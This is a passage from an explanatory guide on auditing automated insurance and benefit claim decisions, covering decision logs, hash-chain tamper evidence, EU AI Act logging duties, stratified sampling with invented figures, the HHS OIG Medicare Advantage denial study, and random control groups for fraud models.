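If the insurer deletes the inputs the model received, the reviewer has to rely on the claim file as it is today. That file contains page 6, because the claimant enclosed it with the appeal. The reviewer might conclude that the model had the surgeon's order and gave it too little weight, or that the hospital didn't send it the first time. The insurer would then retrain a model that was working properly or blame the hospital, while the intake tool kept skipping pages.

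If the inputs are restored and the threshold is deleted, the reviewer still has the score of 0.83. Suppose the system owner lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 on 1 May to save adjusters' time. Under the old setting, this claim would have reached the adjuster without a recommendation to deny. Unless someone logged the change elsewhere, the reviewer can't discover this or identify the other claims the change affected, which scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

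Deleting the adjuster's screen is the least fair of the three omissions. Without it, the record shows that adjuster 31 denied a claim in ninety seconds although the file contained six pages of hospital notes, but not that the screen presented a confident summary and no warning. A manager who read this record would probably send the adjuster for training, although adding the line "1 page not processed" to the screen would be cheaper and better.

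### Replaying a decision and judging it

Suppose the reviewer runs the stored inputs through version 4.2 of the model and it returns 0.83 and a recommendation to deny, as it did in May. This is good evidence that the stored inputs and version number are right, but it doesn't show whether the insurer should have paid.

Solozobov points out that many logging systems keep enough to replay a decision but too little to evaluate it. To evaluate it, a reviewer needs to know whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task, and whether the case met the conditions for a person to step in. The invented record covers this with the count of pages received and read, the edition of the benefit rules, and the adjuster's screen. Of these, a replay needs only the rules, and only if the model applies them.

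Cobbe and colleagues take their approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts mostly examine how a decision was made rather than whether the outcome was right. They ask whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and actually made the decision instead of handing it to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer in any sector can examine the process in the same way, without understanding how the model works inside, though they do not propose imposing these legal standards on private companies.

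The invented denial fails this kind of review because nobody considered page 6. It is also doubtful that the adjuster really made the decision. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what people actually do because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure. The staff manual might require adjusters to open the full file before every denial, but the unopened link is better evidence of what happened here.

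An English court usually reviews only how a decision was made, but a claims reviewer also has to check whether it was correct. A careless process sometimes produces a correct denial, and the claimant is owed money only if the denial was wrong, which sometimes happens even when the process was careful. The record therefore also has to contain the full documents, the policy wording and the benefit rules in force at the time, so that a reviewer can make a reference decision.

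Even a complete record shows only what the system received, not what it should have received. Solozobov describes a payment that would score 0.85 for fraud risk with correct data but scores 0.62 because the customer's recent history has not arrived. The payment falls below the review threshold, so nobody opens a case, and its record looks just like that of a harmless payment. Solozobov adds that wrong findings against people can go undetected in the same way when those people have no accessible way to appeal, as with some automated suspensions of welfare payments. In the invented quarter, 4,560 denied claimants never appealed, and it may be impossible to tell from their records which denials were wrong.

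Monitoring catches some of these faults. For instance, a table that has stopped updating tends to produce suspiciously uniform values. But the usual checks, which examine each variable separately, will miss an error that leaves the overall pattern of values unchanged. To find such an error, the reviewer has to go back to the source. For a few dozen denied claims, that could mean asking the hospital to resend its records and comparing them with what the insurer stored.

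The record of a single claim won't contain everything a reviewer needs. Other parts of the audit trail should show why the organisation chose 0.80 as the threshold, who approved it and which test results supported it. Cobbe and colleagues say an organisation should keep such records from the first definition of the problem through procurement, data collection, training and testing. They suspect that many gaps arise because the people in charge don't think to document the organisational side.

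### What language models and agents add

The model file, settings and inputs are usually enough to replay a conventional fraud score. Replaying a language model's summary of a medical file requires more records, and replaying the work of an agent that can act on the file requires still more.

| Extra field | Entry (all invented) | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full instructions, including "summarise in no more than four lines" | Whether the instructions caused an omission |
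| Retrieved documents | Three passages that a search tool supplied, in order, from the 2025 policy booklet | Whether the model worked from outdated wording |
| Model build | The vendor's exact build identifier, and not only the product name | Whether the vendor changed the model |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; no fixed seed | How much the output depended on chance |
| Tool calls | Each request that the agent sent to another system, with the reply | What the agent did, and what information it received on the way |
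| Permissions | May read claims and draft letters; may not send letters or issue payments; who granted this, and when | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |

The sampling settings matter because a language model writes a text one small piece at a time, usually a word or part of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one partly at random. The *temperature* controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely piece, and the *seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. If there is a 99% chance at each step of picking the same piece as last time, the chance of getting an identical 200-step summary is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Most differences will be harmless, such as "required" instead of "needed", but now and then only one version will include the surgeon's order.

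Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't guarantee the same answer. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order a server uses can depend on how many other requests it is handling. If two options are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which then affects the rest of the text. The vendor may also have changed the build, or the search tool may return different passages because somebody has updated the policy library. Agents vary even more. Solozobov notes that they revise their own work and delegate parts of it, so a request can lead to different results even if its meaning hasn't changed.

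The organisation has to store the output because it may never be able to produce it again. Rerunning the model can still be useful if the reviewer does it many times. In a hypothetical case where 6 of 20 reruns leave out the surgeon's order, the summaries are unreliable for this type of file, and the omission the adjuster saw was not just bad luck. If the records include the model's explanation of its own reasoning, that explanation is another output, and a reviewer should not treat it as a description of how the model reached its answer.

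An insurer that buys its model may be unable to fill in some of these fields. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to examine this problem. Under EU law, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's general-purpose model is responsible for the finished system, but it may not be able to get the technical information needed to document it. Their example is a system that screens job applicants, but an insurer that builds a claims tool on a vendor's language model would depend on its vendor similarly. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. An insurer should ask for build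 identifiers and access to logs before it signs the contract.

When agents handle a claim, there may be no single moment of decision to record. One agent might read the medical file, another check the policy and a third draft the denial letter, each with its own log and perhaps its own clock. The logs might show that the third agent called the letter system at 10:13, but not why it had the authority to do so or which earlier results it relied on. Solozobov proposes that the record trace the delegation from one agent to the next. Every task could have an identifier that also names the task it came from, and every agent could act under its own identity instead of using an adjuster's login.

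Solozobov also rated how many of the six groups of fields different systems fill without extra logging. Systems that follow only fixed rules fill five, a model combined with fixed rules fills three, a model with a human reviewer fills one, and a group of agents built on language models fills none. These are one researcher's ratings, not measurements, and they don't cover a single agent with a fixed set of tools. Surprisingly, adding rules to a model helps more than adding a person. Fixed rules leave a record of the threshold and the reason for escalating a case, whereas people leave a reason only if asked. It would make sense for an insurer that wants to try agents to let the agent propose a payment and have a simple, logged rule release it.

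### What a hash chain can prove

Even a good record is of little use if someone can quietly edit it after a complaint arrives. The usual protection relies on a *hash*, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a modern formula, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash.

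In a *hash chain*, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If H is the formula, then:

- hash 1 = H(record 1)
- hash 2 = H(record 2 and hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(record 3 and hash 2)

Here are three linked events from the invented claim. Real hashes are much longer than these invented ones.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 May, 10:13: model recommends denial, score 0.83 | none | 7c1e |
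| 2 | 12 May, 10:15: adjuster 31 denies | 7c1e | a42b |
| 3 | 13 May: letter goes out | a42b | 05f9 |

After the appeal, someone changes the score in record 1 to 0.97 so that the denial looks clear-cut. Record 1 now gives the hash d3b8, but record 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. If they change record 2 to match, its hash changes too and no longer matches the one in record 3. Deleting record 2 would also be noticeable, because record 3 would refer to a missing record. The June reversal is added as a new record that refers back to the original decision, so nobody has to alter the old ones.

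However, a person who controls the entire log can rewrite all three records and produce a new chain with no mismatch. The chain protects against this only if somebody else has a copy of the latest hash. If the reviewer receives the hash 05f9 on the evening of 13 May, any later rewrite of those records will end in a different hash. The reviewer can also use the copy to detect whether the most recent records were removed, because the shorter chain would still look valid on its own.

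In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) presents a prototype that adds digital signatures and numbers every record, and describes its limits. Whoever controls the signing key can prepare two versions of the log and show them to different people. An operator can restore an older copy of the whole log, or leave out records that the system has not yet sealed into a signed batch. The prototype also accepts the model name, the user's identity and the time from other software without checking them, so if an adjuster works under a colleague's login, the log will record the colleague's name.

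A chain also cannot reveal a decision that nobody logged. Numbering the records reveals when someone has removed one, because its number is missing, but an unlogged decision leaves no gap because it was never given a number.

Crashes can also destroy records. If a system confirms a decision to the adjuster before saving the record to disk, a power failure between the two steps loses the record but leaves the decision in force. Beshane measured how much waiting for the disk slows the system. On one computer, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting and about 240 when it waited. The slower rate would hardly be acceptable for a busy payment network, but it would let the invented insurer log its 100,000 quarterly claims in about seven minutes.

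Neither speed nor storage space is a good reason for an insurer or benefit agency to keep only minimal records. Solozobov suggests keeping full records only for important or unusual decisions, because very fast systems can't keep up with more, and estimates that a full record takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. Even at 20 kilobytes each, full records of every claim in the invented quarter would take about 2 gigabytes, not counting the scanned documents, which the insurer has to store anyway.

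### Checking that the log is complete

The reviewer needs counts from outside the log to find decisions that never entered it. Almost every decided claim results in a payment or a letter. The payment count should come from the bank or the finance department, and the letter count from the company that prints and posts the letters, because the system owner doesn't control these sources.

Suppose that in the invented quarter the adjusters paid all 15,000 claims that reached them without a denial recommendation. The insurer then paid 95,200 claims (80,000 automatically, those 15,000, and the 200 in which adjusters overrode the model) and denied 4,800. The reviewer compares these with the log:

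| Invented quarter | Decision log | Outside count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid claims | 95,200 | 95,200 (bank) | 0 |
| Denial letters | 4,740 | 4,800 (printing company) | 60 |

Sixty people received denial letters for which no decision record exists. That is only 1.25% of denials, but records are rarely missing at random. The logging may have failed one weekend while the model kept running, or one office may still use an older system that everyone thought the insurer had switched off. No sample drawn from the log, however large, would include these claims.

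The reviewer should match claims one by one on the claim number, because totals can agree even when the log is wrong. This would happen if the log was missing 60 paid claims and contained 60 others twice. Some differences will be legitimate. One claim can lead to several payments, the insurer may resend a letter after a change of address, and the letter for a decision on 30 June may go out in July. The reviewer should agree on rules for these cases before counting.

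It also helps to check that each denial in the log has a matching letter. A missing letter may mean that the claimant never learned of the decision and so had no chance to appeal.

Both counts omit claims that the insurer has neither paid nor denied. A model that repeatedly requests more documents can leave claimants without money for months and never produce a denial. To find these claims, the reviewer can take the number of claims received and subtract those paid, denied or withdrawn. The remainder should equal the number of claims still open, and the oldest of those are worth examining.

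### The EU's logging duties

Reviewers in the European Union will also have a legal minimum to check against. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider (broadly, the organisation that develops the system) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A benefit agency that builds its own claims model can be both provider and deployer.

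Solozobov describes the required logs as tamper-resistant, but Article 12 does not mention tampering or hash chains. It lists specific required fields only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. A benefit agency could probably comply while keeping logs that omit the adjuster's screen and the letter, so compliance with the Act doesn't show that a reviewer can reconstruct a decision. Beshane adds that logging can support human oversight, which the Act requires separately, but cannot alone satisfy that requirement.

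The Act covers public benefits much more clearly than private claims. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This covers a benefit agency's claims model and would usually cover a private contractor's model that does the same work. For private insurance, the list includes only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A model that decides motor or home claims is therefore outside this part of the list, and one that only decides private health claims seems to be too. If the same model also helps to set premiums for individuals, the insurer should assume that the duties apply. Some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile individuals.

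None of these logging duties is in force yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Agencies that wait until then to start logging will have no records of earlier decisions to compare with the new ones, which makes drift harder to detect.

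### How long to keep the records

Six months is a short time to keep logs for a claims review. If the full review is held each December, logs from April could already be gone. The insurer also needs these records to reopen older wrong denials, and if a record has been deleted, the insurer may never find out that it owes the claimant money.

The longer records are stored, the greater the chance that they will leak. A full set of decision records puts diagnoses, income and family circumstances in one place, along with a minute-by-minute account of how each adjuster works. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records can also attract police and surveillance programmes, and that the danger is greatest for people who are already vulnerable. Recording everything can also make a review worse, because the useful evidence becomes harder to find.

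Solozobov proposes storing hashes in place of personal data. A reviewer can use a hash to confirm that a document has not changed, but not to decide whether the patient needed daily therapy. Hashing may also fail to protect the patient. Beshane notes that it does not hide values that are easy to guess, and a diagnosis code comes from a public list of tens of thousands. A computer can hash the whole list in well under a second and look for a match. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

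It is better to leave the documents in the claim file, where access rules already apply, and put only a reference and a keyed hash in the log. The insurer can then delete a document when its retention period ends without breaking the chain, because the chain doesn't contain the document itself. The log should also record who opens a document for a review, since Cobbe and colleagues recommend that organisations log access to records.

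Denials should have the longest retention period because deleting their records can harm claimants most. It seems reasonable to keep the full record of a denial until the claimant can no longer appeal or sue and the insurer has finished the corrections arising from at least one full review of that period. For claims paid in full, the insurer could delete the documents after the next full review but keep the versions, scores and dates for comparison. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and the list of audit questions can help them apply that limit. If nobody can name a question that a field would help to answer, the organisation should stop collecting it.

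## Which decisions should be sampled, and how many?

Once the decision log matches the outside counts of payments and letters, the reviewer can choose which claims to read. Reading all 100,000 claims in the invented quarter at 45 minutes each would take 75,000 hours, so the reviewer reads a few hundred and uses them to estimate the rest. The estimate applies only to decisions on the list the reviewer draws from, called the *sampling frame*. A gap in this list does more harm than a small sample, because reading more claims from the list won't recover the missing decisions.

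### What the sampling frame leaves out

A system owner asked for "the model's decisions" may well send a list of denials, since people complain about those. That list omits the automatic payments, which make up 80% of the invented quarter. Some of those payments will be too high and others too low. If a doctor asks for 14 days of rehabilitation and the model approves 5, the claims system may record the claim as paid, so the frame should mark partial payments separately.

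Withdrawn and delayed claims are even easier to miss. A real quarter would include some, whereas every claim in the invented quarter ends in a payment or a denial. Suppose the insurer also carried over 1,600 unfinished claims from the previous quarter, and by the end of June claimants have withdrawn 600 of them and are still waiting on the other 1,000. Some people withdraw because another insurer has paid. Others give up after the insurer asks for the same letter a third time. The result for them is much the same as a denial, except that they have no denial letter to appeal against.

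A delayed claim has no final decision to examine. The reviewer can instead check whether the insurer needed the documents it last requested, and whether it already had them.

### The routing decision

A review that covers only denials also misses how a claim came to be at risk of denial. In July 2026, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that Cigna and Aetna have said much the same. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners told TechTarget that this is technically true, but that the technology "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Clinicians therefore no longer see a random mix of requests. Sutter's company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she is not a neutral source, but her account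 is compatible with what the insurers say.

In a hypothetical case, the model immediately approves 90% of requests from one hospital and 60% from another, perhaps because the second hospital's forms are harder for the software to read. Clinicians then deny 20% of the requests they see from each. The overall denial rate is 2% at the first hospital (20% of 10%) and 8% at the second (20% of 40%). A reviewer who reads only denials will find that the clinicians treated both hospitals alike, and may find every denial correct.

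To detect the difference, the reviewer needs a sampling frame that lists every request when it arrives and records the route it took. The reviewer can then sample requests from both routes and have a clinician decide them without knowing which route each took. If the first hospital's approved requests lack the same documents that got the second hospital's requests denied, the fault is in the routing.

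Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates by service and specialty, separately for requests that do and don't go to a clinician. Outsiders may never get these rates, but an internal reviewer can calculate them from the log without opening any case files.

### From a simple sample to a stratified one

A simple random sample gives every claim the same chance of selection, which is fair but wasteful when the reviewer cares most about a small group. Denials make up 4.8% of the invented quarter, so a simple random sample of 400 claims would contain about 19 of them (400 × 0.048 = 19.2), along with 320 automatic payments and probably one override or none. If 3 of the 19 denials were wrong, the estimated wrong-denial rate would be 16%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 38%. The reviewer would have to draw more than 8,000 claims to collect 400 denials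 this way.

A *stratified sample* avoids this. The reviewer divides the frame into groups (*strata*), draws at random within each one, and weights the results to represent the whole frame. In the sample below, a decision counts as wrong when it differs from the reference decision. The planning example had 24 wrong denials out of 400, but the invented review used from here on has 60.

| Invented quarter | Claims | Claims read | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
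|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments | 80,000 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1,600 |
| Other adjuster decisions | 15,000 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 600 |
| Denials | 4,800 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 720 |
| Overrides | 200 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| All claims | 100,000 | 1,100 | 86 | 2.94% (weighted) | 2,940 |

The reviewer should save a copy of the sampling frame before the draw and record the software's random seed, so that anyone can repeat the draw and get the same claims. Without these records, the system owner can suspect the reviewer of picking bad cases, and nobody can disprove it.

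Dividing the 86 wrong decisions by the 1,100 claims read gives 7.8%, which is meaningless, because the reviewer deliberately read far more denials than their share. The correct estimate multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of all claims:

overall error rate = Σ (Nₕ / N) × (xₕ / nₕ)

Here N is the number of all claims, Nₕ the number in group h, nₕ the number read from that group, and xₕ the number found wrong. The sign Σ means that the reviewer adds up the results for all the groups:

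0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.048 × 15% + 0.002 × 10% = 2.94%

An insurer could truthfully report that 97% of its claims decisions were correct even if about one in seven of its denials was wrong. The overall figure also gives an overpayment the same weight as a wrongly refused treatment, and it changes little when denials become less accurate. If the wrong-denial rate doubled to 30%, the overall error rate would rise only to 3.66%, which is within the margin of error of the original estimate (about 1.8% to 4.1%).

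About 86% of the uncertainty behind that margin comes from the automatic payments, because there are so many of them. The overall rate is less useful for this review than the error rates of individual groups, so the reviewer should first decide which group's rate matters most, then give that group enough cases. Sampling for the most precise overall rate would instead mean reading about 770 automatic payments and only 120 denials in a sample of 1,100 claims.

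Sometimes a sample has to leave out a whole group. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and many other state benefits, samples payments to estimate fraud and error. The benefits it sampled in 2025–26 made up 91% of its benefit spending, according to the *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. For a benefit it did not measure that year, DWP uses the last measured rate of fraud and error. If it has never measured the benefit, it typically uses the rate for a similar one.

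An insurer could do the same for automatic payments if the report labels the figure as borrowed, but the shortcut is riskier when the missing group makes up 80% of claims. If the insurer assumed an error rate of 2% for that group and the true rate was 4%, it would report an overall rate of about 2.9% when the true overall rate was about 4.5%.

### How many claims are enough

The 15% estimate for denials comes from 400 of the 4,800, so another random draw would give a slightly different result. The usual margin of error for a rate p found in n cases is:

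1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.15 and n = 400, this comes to 3.5 percentage points. A slightly better formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 12% to 19%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. Across all 4,800 denials, the estimate is 720 wrong denials, with a plausible range of about 570 to 900.

That result is clearly above the 5% limit used in the planning example. The earlier result of 24 wrong denials gives an estimate of 6%, but the range is about 4% to 9%, so the true rate could be under the limit.

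More reading narrows the range, but slowly. To halve the margin, the reviewer must read four times as many claims.

| Denials read (invented) | Wrong | 95% range | Reading time at 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 9% to 24% | 60 hours |
| 200 | 30 | 11% to 21% | 150 hours |
| 400 | 60 | 12% to 19% | 300 hours |
| 1,600 | 240 | 13% to 17% | 1,200 hours |

These ranges would be slightly narrower if they accounted for the limited number of denials being sampled from, but the difference matters only in the last row. For most purposes, a sample of 400 seems sensible. A short quarterly check of 80 denials is enough to detect a severe problem but not to measure a modest change.

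Many organisations set a percentage instead, such as 5% of all decisions. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs, who promotes his own governance method in the article, warns that insurers tend to cut this percentage as AI increases the number of decisions, until most decisions get no meaningful scrutiny. He is right that no percentage suits every decision. However, the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on how many claims the reviewer reads, so a smaller percentage doesn't necessarily make the estimate worse. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points when drawn from 4,800 denials and 3.5 when drawn from 480,000.

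The number of people affected, however, does grow with volume. If 15% of 480,000 denials are wrong, that is 72,000 wrong denials, and reviewing the same 400 files would leave nearly all of the people affected unidentified. Arthurs's worry applies better to this problem than to the precision of the estimate.

### The inspector general's sample

In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published a study of a stratified sample of Medicare Advantage denials. Its design is still a useful model for a claims review, although the denials date from June 2019 and the study did not test AI systems.

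HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled from all the denials issued in one week by 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. Only 12,452 of the 282,830 denials were refusals of prior authorization, and the rest were refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. A simple random sample of 500 would have contained about 22 prior authorization denials. The investigators instead divided the denials into seven strata by type and by how many denials each insurer had issued, and drew 250 denials of each type.

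When experts opened the 500 files, they found 70 that did not belong in the study. Some were duplicates. Others were bills that the provider expected the insurer to refuse and submitted because a second insurer wanted proof of the refusal. At the insurer with the most payment denials, this affected 39 of the 70 sampled cases. The investigators excluded the ineligible cases and lowered their estimate of genuine payment denials across the 15 insurers from 270,378 to 160,378. An internal reviewer who removes ineligible cases also needs to lower the estimated total of denials, or the estimated number of wrong denials will be too high.

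Coding experts and physicians then judged the remaining 430 cases. After weighting, 13.3% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% range: 8.9% to 19.3%), as were 18.1% of the payment denials (95% range: 11.7% to 26.8%). These rates amount to about 1,600 prior authorization denials and about 29,000 payment denials in a single week.

The ranges are wide partly because HHS OIG sampled a smaller share of denials from the insurers that had the most, to spare them too many file requests. Each prior authorization denial sampled from the two largest groups represented about 104 denials, while each from the nine smallest represented about 21. One wrong denial in the largest groups therefore moved the estimate about five times as far as one in the smallest. With equal weights, the same number of cases would have given a range of roughly 10% to 18%.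 An internal reviewer who can copy files straight from the claims database has no reason to accept the wider range.

ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the impression given by the study misleading because insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018. Applying the study's 13% to the remaining 5% suggests that about 0.7% of all requests ended in a denial that Medicare's rules did not support, although the two figures come from different years. The 0.7% figure is useful for judging the whole programme, while the 13% figure is more relevant to someone whose request was denied. ThinkAdvisor also gives the raw count, 33 of 247 prior authorization cases, which is a small sample, though the published range already accounts for its size.

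The sample covered only one week, which is a stronger reason for caution. HHS OIG multiplied that week's wrong prior authorization denials by 52 to get about 85,000 a year, but a week in June may not resemble one in January, when benefits often change. The sample was also too small to estimate how common each cause was. Estimating how many wrong denials came from missing documents, for example, takes more cases than estimating the overall rate of wrong denials.

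HHS OIG also found that insurers had reversed only about one in five of the wrong prior authorization denials within three months. A review based on successful appeals would have missed most of the rest.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this sample. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) counted denials and appeals without reassessing the individual cases. It found that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those appealed. If every overturned denial was wrong, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17% (if all the unappealed denials were right) to 99% (if they were all wrong).

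Even 17% is not a safe minimum. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that insurers may reverse a denial to keep it from reaching an outside reviewer, whose disagreement could lower the plan's quality rating. Reversal rates also vary widely by type of care. In a companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers overturned 43% of appealed denials of inpatient rehabilitation, with individual insurers ranging from 14% to 86%. Explaining such differences requires reading the files, which HHS OIG plans to do for a sample of post-acute cases, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

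### Faults too rare for the sample

Suppose the reviewer reads 300 automatic payments and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit. If a share p of payments is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen payments is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

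For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. With no errors in 300 cases, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 80,000 automatic payments is 800, so there could still be hundreds of wrong payments even if the sample contains none.

The same formula gives the number of cases needed to catch a rare fault. The reviewer needs about 3/0.001, or 3,000, cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one claim in a thousand. The 400 automatic payments in the invented review would have only a one-in-three chance of including an example. If each payment took 15 minutes to check, 3,000 would take 750 hours, which is more time than the whole annual review takes.

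Searching the records is often easier than reading a sample. If the log stores how many pages the insurer received and how many the intake tool read, a query can find every claim with a skipped page, even if there are only twenty. Queries can also find payments under an expired benefit rule or two payments for the same treatment. They can't find a fault nobody has thought of, which is the main reason to keep reading random claims.

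A single sampled case can reveal an error to search for in other cases. In the 2022 study, one insurer investigated a denied $108 bill for physical therapy and found that its software had failed to send certain claims for manual review. The insurer told HHS OIG that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

One insurer noticed an error only after investigators had asked for the file. In a few cases, insurers reversed denials while preparing files for the study, and HHS OIG left those reversals out of its estimates because they might not have happened without the study. An internal reviewer should therefore copy the sampled records before telling the system owner which claims were sampled.

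### When to choose cases deliberately

A reviewer who already suspects a problem can save time by looking where it is likely to be. They might read denials that an adjuster approved in under a minute, claims that scored just above the threshold, or claims that drew complaints. HHS OIG similarly suggested that the federal Medicare agency focus its audits of insurers on services with a history of improper denials. Those audits already sample denials but do not calculate an error rate.

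A targeted sample cannot give an error rate for all claims, because the reviewer chose cases that were more likely to be wrong. DWP, for instance, runs Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, and is testing a model to help choose the claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of these reviews found payment errors. That figure helps in judging how many people go through a review that finds no payment error, but it doesn't show that 21% of all Universal Credit claims contain errors.

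The reviewer can have both targeting and a rate by turning the suspicious cases into a stratum. Suppose 300 of the 4,800 invented denials have a skipped page. The reviewer reads 100 of those at random and finds 45 wrong, then reads 300 of the other 4,500 and finds 39 wrong. The raw result is 84 wrong out of 400, or 21%. The weighted result is:

(300 × 45% + 4,500 × 13%) / 4,800 = 15%

So the reviewer gets the same overall estimate as before, plus strong evidence that skipped pages lead to wrong denials. This works only if the reviewer can list every claim in the suspicious group and picks claims from that list at random.

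### Random control groups for fraud models

Fraud models create a sampling problem because investigators normally look only at the claims the model flags. In a separate invented example, a model flags 1,000 of 100,000 claims and investigators confirm fraud in 300. The system owner can say that 30% of flags were correct, but nobody can tell from the flagged claims how much fraud there was among the other 99,000. If 0.1% of those were fraudulent, the model missed about 100 cases and caught 75% of all fraud. If 1% were fraudulent, it missed 990 and caught only 23%.

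Retraining can make this worse if the new version learns only from investigated claims, because it gets no examples of the fraud that the old version missed. It may become very good at finding the kinds of fraud that the insurer already looks for.

A *random control group* solves both problems. The insurer also sends investigators a random selection of unflagged claims, without telling them which claims the model flagged. If they find fraud in 10 out of 1,000 unflagged claims, the insurer can estimate that the model missed fraud in 1% of all unflagged claims, or 990 cases. The range is wide, from about 540 to 1,800, but it lets the insurer estimate that the model catches between 14% and 36% of the fraud that investigators can recognise.

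DWP uses this method for a model that scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular one. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that the department sends caseworkers a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk, partly to monitor what the model misses, mixed with an equal number of randomly selected high-risk requests. The caseworkers don't see a risk rating or know that the model generated the referral, so they have less reason to expect fraud. A later record with the same title adds that the model learns from the outcomes of past requests, so the control group is also useful for retraining.

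The department reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective than the random sample at identifying fraudulent requests, but it doesn't fully explain the calculation. If DWP had simply counted fraud in the sample, which was half high-risk and half low-risk requests, the figure could hardly have exceeded 2. Even with no fraud among the low-risk requests, the sample's fraud rate would still be half that of the high-risk group. DWP probably weighted the two halves to match their true shares, but the published description doesn't mention this.

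A multiple like 2.9 also doesn't show the actual rates. The model's flags could be right about 3% of the time when random selection finds fraud in 1% of requests, in which case about 97 of every 100 people flagged would have done nothing wrong. The multiple would be the same if the flags were right 58% of the time and random selection found fraud in 20% of requests.

DWP's permanent secretary told Parliament in December 2025 that the department had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The control group evidently doesn't provide that measurement, perhaps because it is too small. The same letter put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, as Civil Service World's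 *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated July, concerns a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness, so more recent figures may exist.

Control groups burden honest people by sending their claims to an investigator. The burden seems modest for the DWP model, where high-risk requests that caseworkers approved had a median delay of one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud check had picked out. An insurer might reasonably exempt urgent treatment from its control group, but then it can't apply the result to urgent claims.

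Random sampling can also measure how much a denial recommendation influences adjusters. Suppose the software hides the recommendation in 300 randomly chosen claims and shows it in 300 others. Adjusters deny 80% of the claims when it is hidden and 96% when it is shown (invented figures). The recommendation then seems to raise the denial rate by about 16 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the extra denials are wrong, but they would be good ones to read first.

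### Comparing groups of claimants

Checking whether a model treats two groups of claimants alike takes more cases than most reviewers expect. Suppose the true wrong-denial rates are 15% in one group and 20% in another. The number of denials to read in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

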